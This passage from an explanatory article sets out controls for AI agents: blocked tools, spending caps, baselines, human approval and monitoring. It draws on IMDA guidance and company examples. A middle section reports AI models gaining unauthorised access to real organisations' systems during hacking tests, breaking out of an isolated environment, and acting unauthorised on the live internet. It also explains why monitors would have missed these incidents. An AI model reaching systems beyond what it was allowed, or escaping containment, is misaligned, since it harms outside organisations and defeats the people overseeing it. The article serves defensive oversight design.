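IMDA prefers to block an agent's access to a forbidden tool rather than rely on instructions not to use it. The agent may misread an instruction such as "never order from an unapproved supplier", or an attacker may override it. IMDA also suggests limits on how often an agent can use a tool. For risks that are hard to define in a fixed rule, such as harmful content, it accepts that an AI model may be the better safeguard.

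IMDA's advice on monitoring covers both kinds of threshold. An operator can set fixed ones, for example on repeated use of a tool within a given time, and can use statistical methods to find unusual behaviour. IMDA also wants each type of alert to have a planned response. A low-priority alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may require the software to stop the agent until somebody has looked at it. If the person who should approve an action can't be reached, the software should refuse it.

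IMDA recommends human approval before actions that are unusual or irreversible, or that have serious consequences. One of its examples of an unusual action is a delivery agent choosing a route twice as long as the median. This combines the two controls by using a baseline to determine when to block an action. But people who receive too many approval requests start to accept them without reading. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an action and how quickly they answer. These measures could reveal that a reviewer is providing no protection, for example by approving 500 requests in a row in two seconds each.

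The framework describes how some companies set their limits. Terminal 3, which sells privacy technology, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director approves a ceiling for the total transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. Because this cap is calculated from expected activity, the operator doesn't have to choose between a uniform cap and a baseline.

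The larger the margin in a payment ceiling, the larger the errors that can get through. Suppose a company has 50 employees who each earn €4,000 a month. Base salaries total €200,000, and a 5% margin raises the ceiling to €210,000. If the agent pays one employee twice, the total is €204,000 and the payment goes through. Comparing each employee's pay with the previous month's would catch the error. If the agent pays everyone twice, the ceiling blocks the transfer, whatever the monitoring software does.

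Dayos, an automation company, scored its IT department's requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos audits a sample of the automated requests afterwards, which is reasonable because it can undo what the agent did.

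US bank regulators have said less about limits for agents. They left agentic AI out of their April guidance on models, and the OCC announced at the time that the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use it.

### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

The examples so far concern money, but an agent can also do harm by acting in the wrong place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident.

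All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. According to Anthropic, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's released models have. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner.

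Nobody seems to have tested a baseline or a destination limit on these runs afterwards, so we can only infer how either would have performed. A baseline of action types could easily have missed the incidents. The tests were meant to see whether a model could break into systems, so attack-like actions were normal. Suppose an ordinary run contains an average of 400 such actions, with a standard deviation of 100. A run that used 450 of them against a real company would be only 0.5 standard deviations above the average. Comparing runs with their peers would not help either, because the other models were doing the same kind of work.

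Because incidents were so rare, even a better detector could have produced mostly false alerts. McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, reports that Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent runs would have produced about 1,410 false alerts and at most three correct ones.

A limit on destinations restricts where an action can go, whatever kind of action it is. If the network had blocked every address outside the test environment, the models could not have reached the three organisations, even if they believed that everything they saw was simulated. A cap on spending or on the number of actions would have helped little, because a single action against the wrong system can do harm.

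However, the tests were already supposed to have such a limit. They were meant to run offline, but the misconfiguration removed the barrier without anyone noticing. The incidents therefore support fixed limits only if somebody checks that the limits work. Before each run, the operator could try to reach a harmless outside address from the test environment and cancel the run if the attempt succeeded. In its guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, IMDA similarly advises attempting forbidden actions before deployment to make sure that the restrictions hold.

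Monitoring can provide a second check if it records connections. In an environment that should be offline, the normal number of outside connections is zero, so the first one is enough reason to stop the run. This simple baseline would need no history, and it should be more precise than searching for addresses in the text of a run. When Anthropic later scanned a larger set of transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, the first stage flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others that were as serious. The earliest happened in April, about three months before Anthropic disclosed it, whereas an alert on outside connections could have come within seconds.

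A destination limit can fail if an agent gets around the software that enforces it. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The most capable agents therefore need more than one barrier.

In the other case, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Blocking every outside address would have defeated the test's purpose. A list of permitted sites might have worked, but the longer the list, the more the operator has to rely on monitoring what the agent does on those sites.

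McKerchar concludes that these are failures of containment, which long-established security practice already addresses. This is persuasive for the misconfigured tests but less so for the institute's tests. Anthropic chose both kinds of control. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that the company added real-time monitoring and strengthened its isolated test environments.

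### A procedure for choosing

An operator can work through the choice in this order:

1. **Reversibility.** If somebody can undo the action cheaply, alerts and later audits may be enough. If nobody can undo it and one mistake would be serious, require human approval or forbid the action.
2. **Speed.** Multiply the fastest rate at which the agent could act by the harm from each action and the time a reviewer needs to stop it. If the result is more than the operator can afford to lose, set a cap. Use the fastest possible rate, because a faulty agent won't keep to its usual one.
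3. **History.** Without a record of normal behaviour, base the cap on the operator's declaration and start collecting data. With a record that the operator trusts, use the baseline to set a closer cap and to raise alerts below it.
4. **Copies.** If several agents can act at once, add a shared cap and monitor their total.

The second step often decides the matter. The office agent normally places 30 orders a day, which a reviewer could easily follow. But if a fault let it place 200 orders of €80 a minute, it would spend €80,000 in a five-minute review. Here are the results for some of the agents in this comparison:

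| Deployment | Can someone undo a mistake? | History | Copies | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that resets passwords | Yes | Plenty | One | Alerts, a limit on resets per hour and regular audits |
| Office purchasing agent | Often, by cancelling the order | 60 working days | One | Budget of €4,000 a day, five payees and alerts from its baseline |
| New shopping agents that use instant transfers | Rarely | None | 1,000 | €500 for each agent, €70,000 for all, and approval for large purchases |
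| Agent in an offline hacking test | Not reliably | A poor guide, because attacks are normal | Many runs | Blocked destinations, a check before each run and a stop at the first outside connection |
| Agent that changes security settings | Sometimes too late | Any | Any | Human approval for every change |

Password resets need an hourly limit even though each one is reversible, because an agent that reset 10,000 in a minute would lock out the whole company until staff undid the damage.

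The right combination of baselines and caps changes when the deployment changes. After a model update, the office agent's old orders are a less reliable guide to its behaviour, so the operator might cut its budget to €3,000 a day for the first week, enough for 37 orders at the average price. If the agent behaves as before, it will reach the limit about one day in ten, and a member of staff can then check that day's orders and approve the rest.
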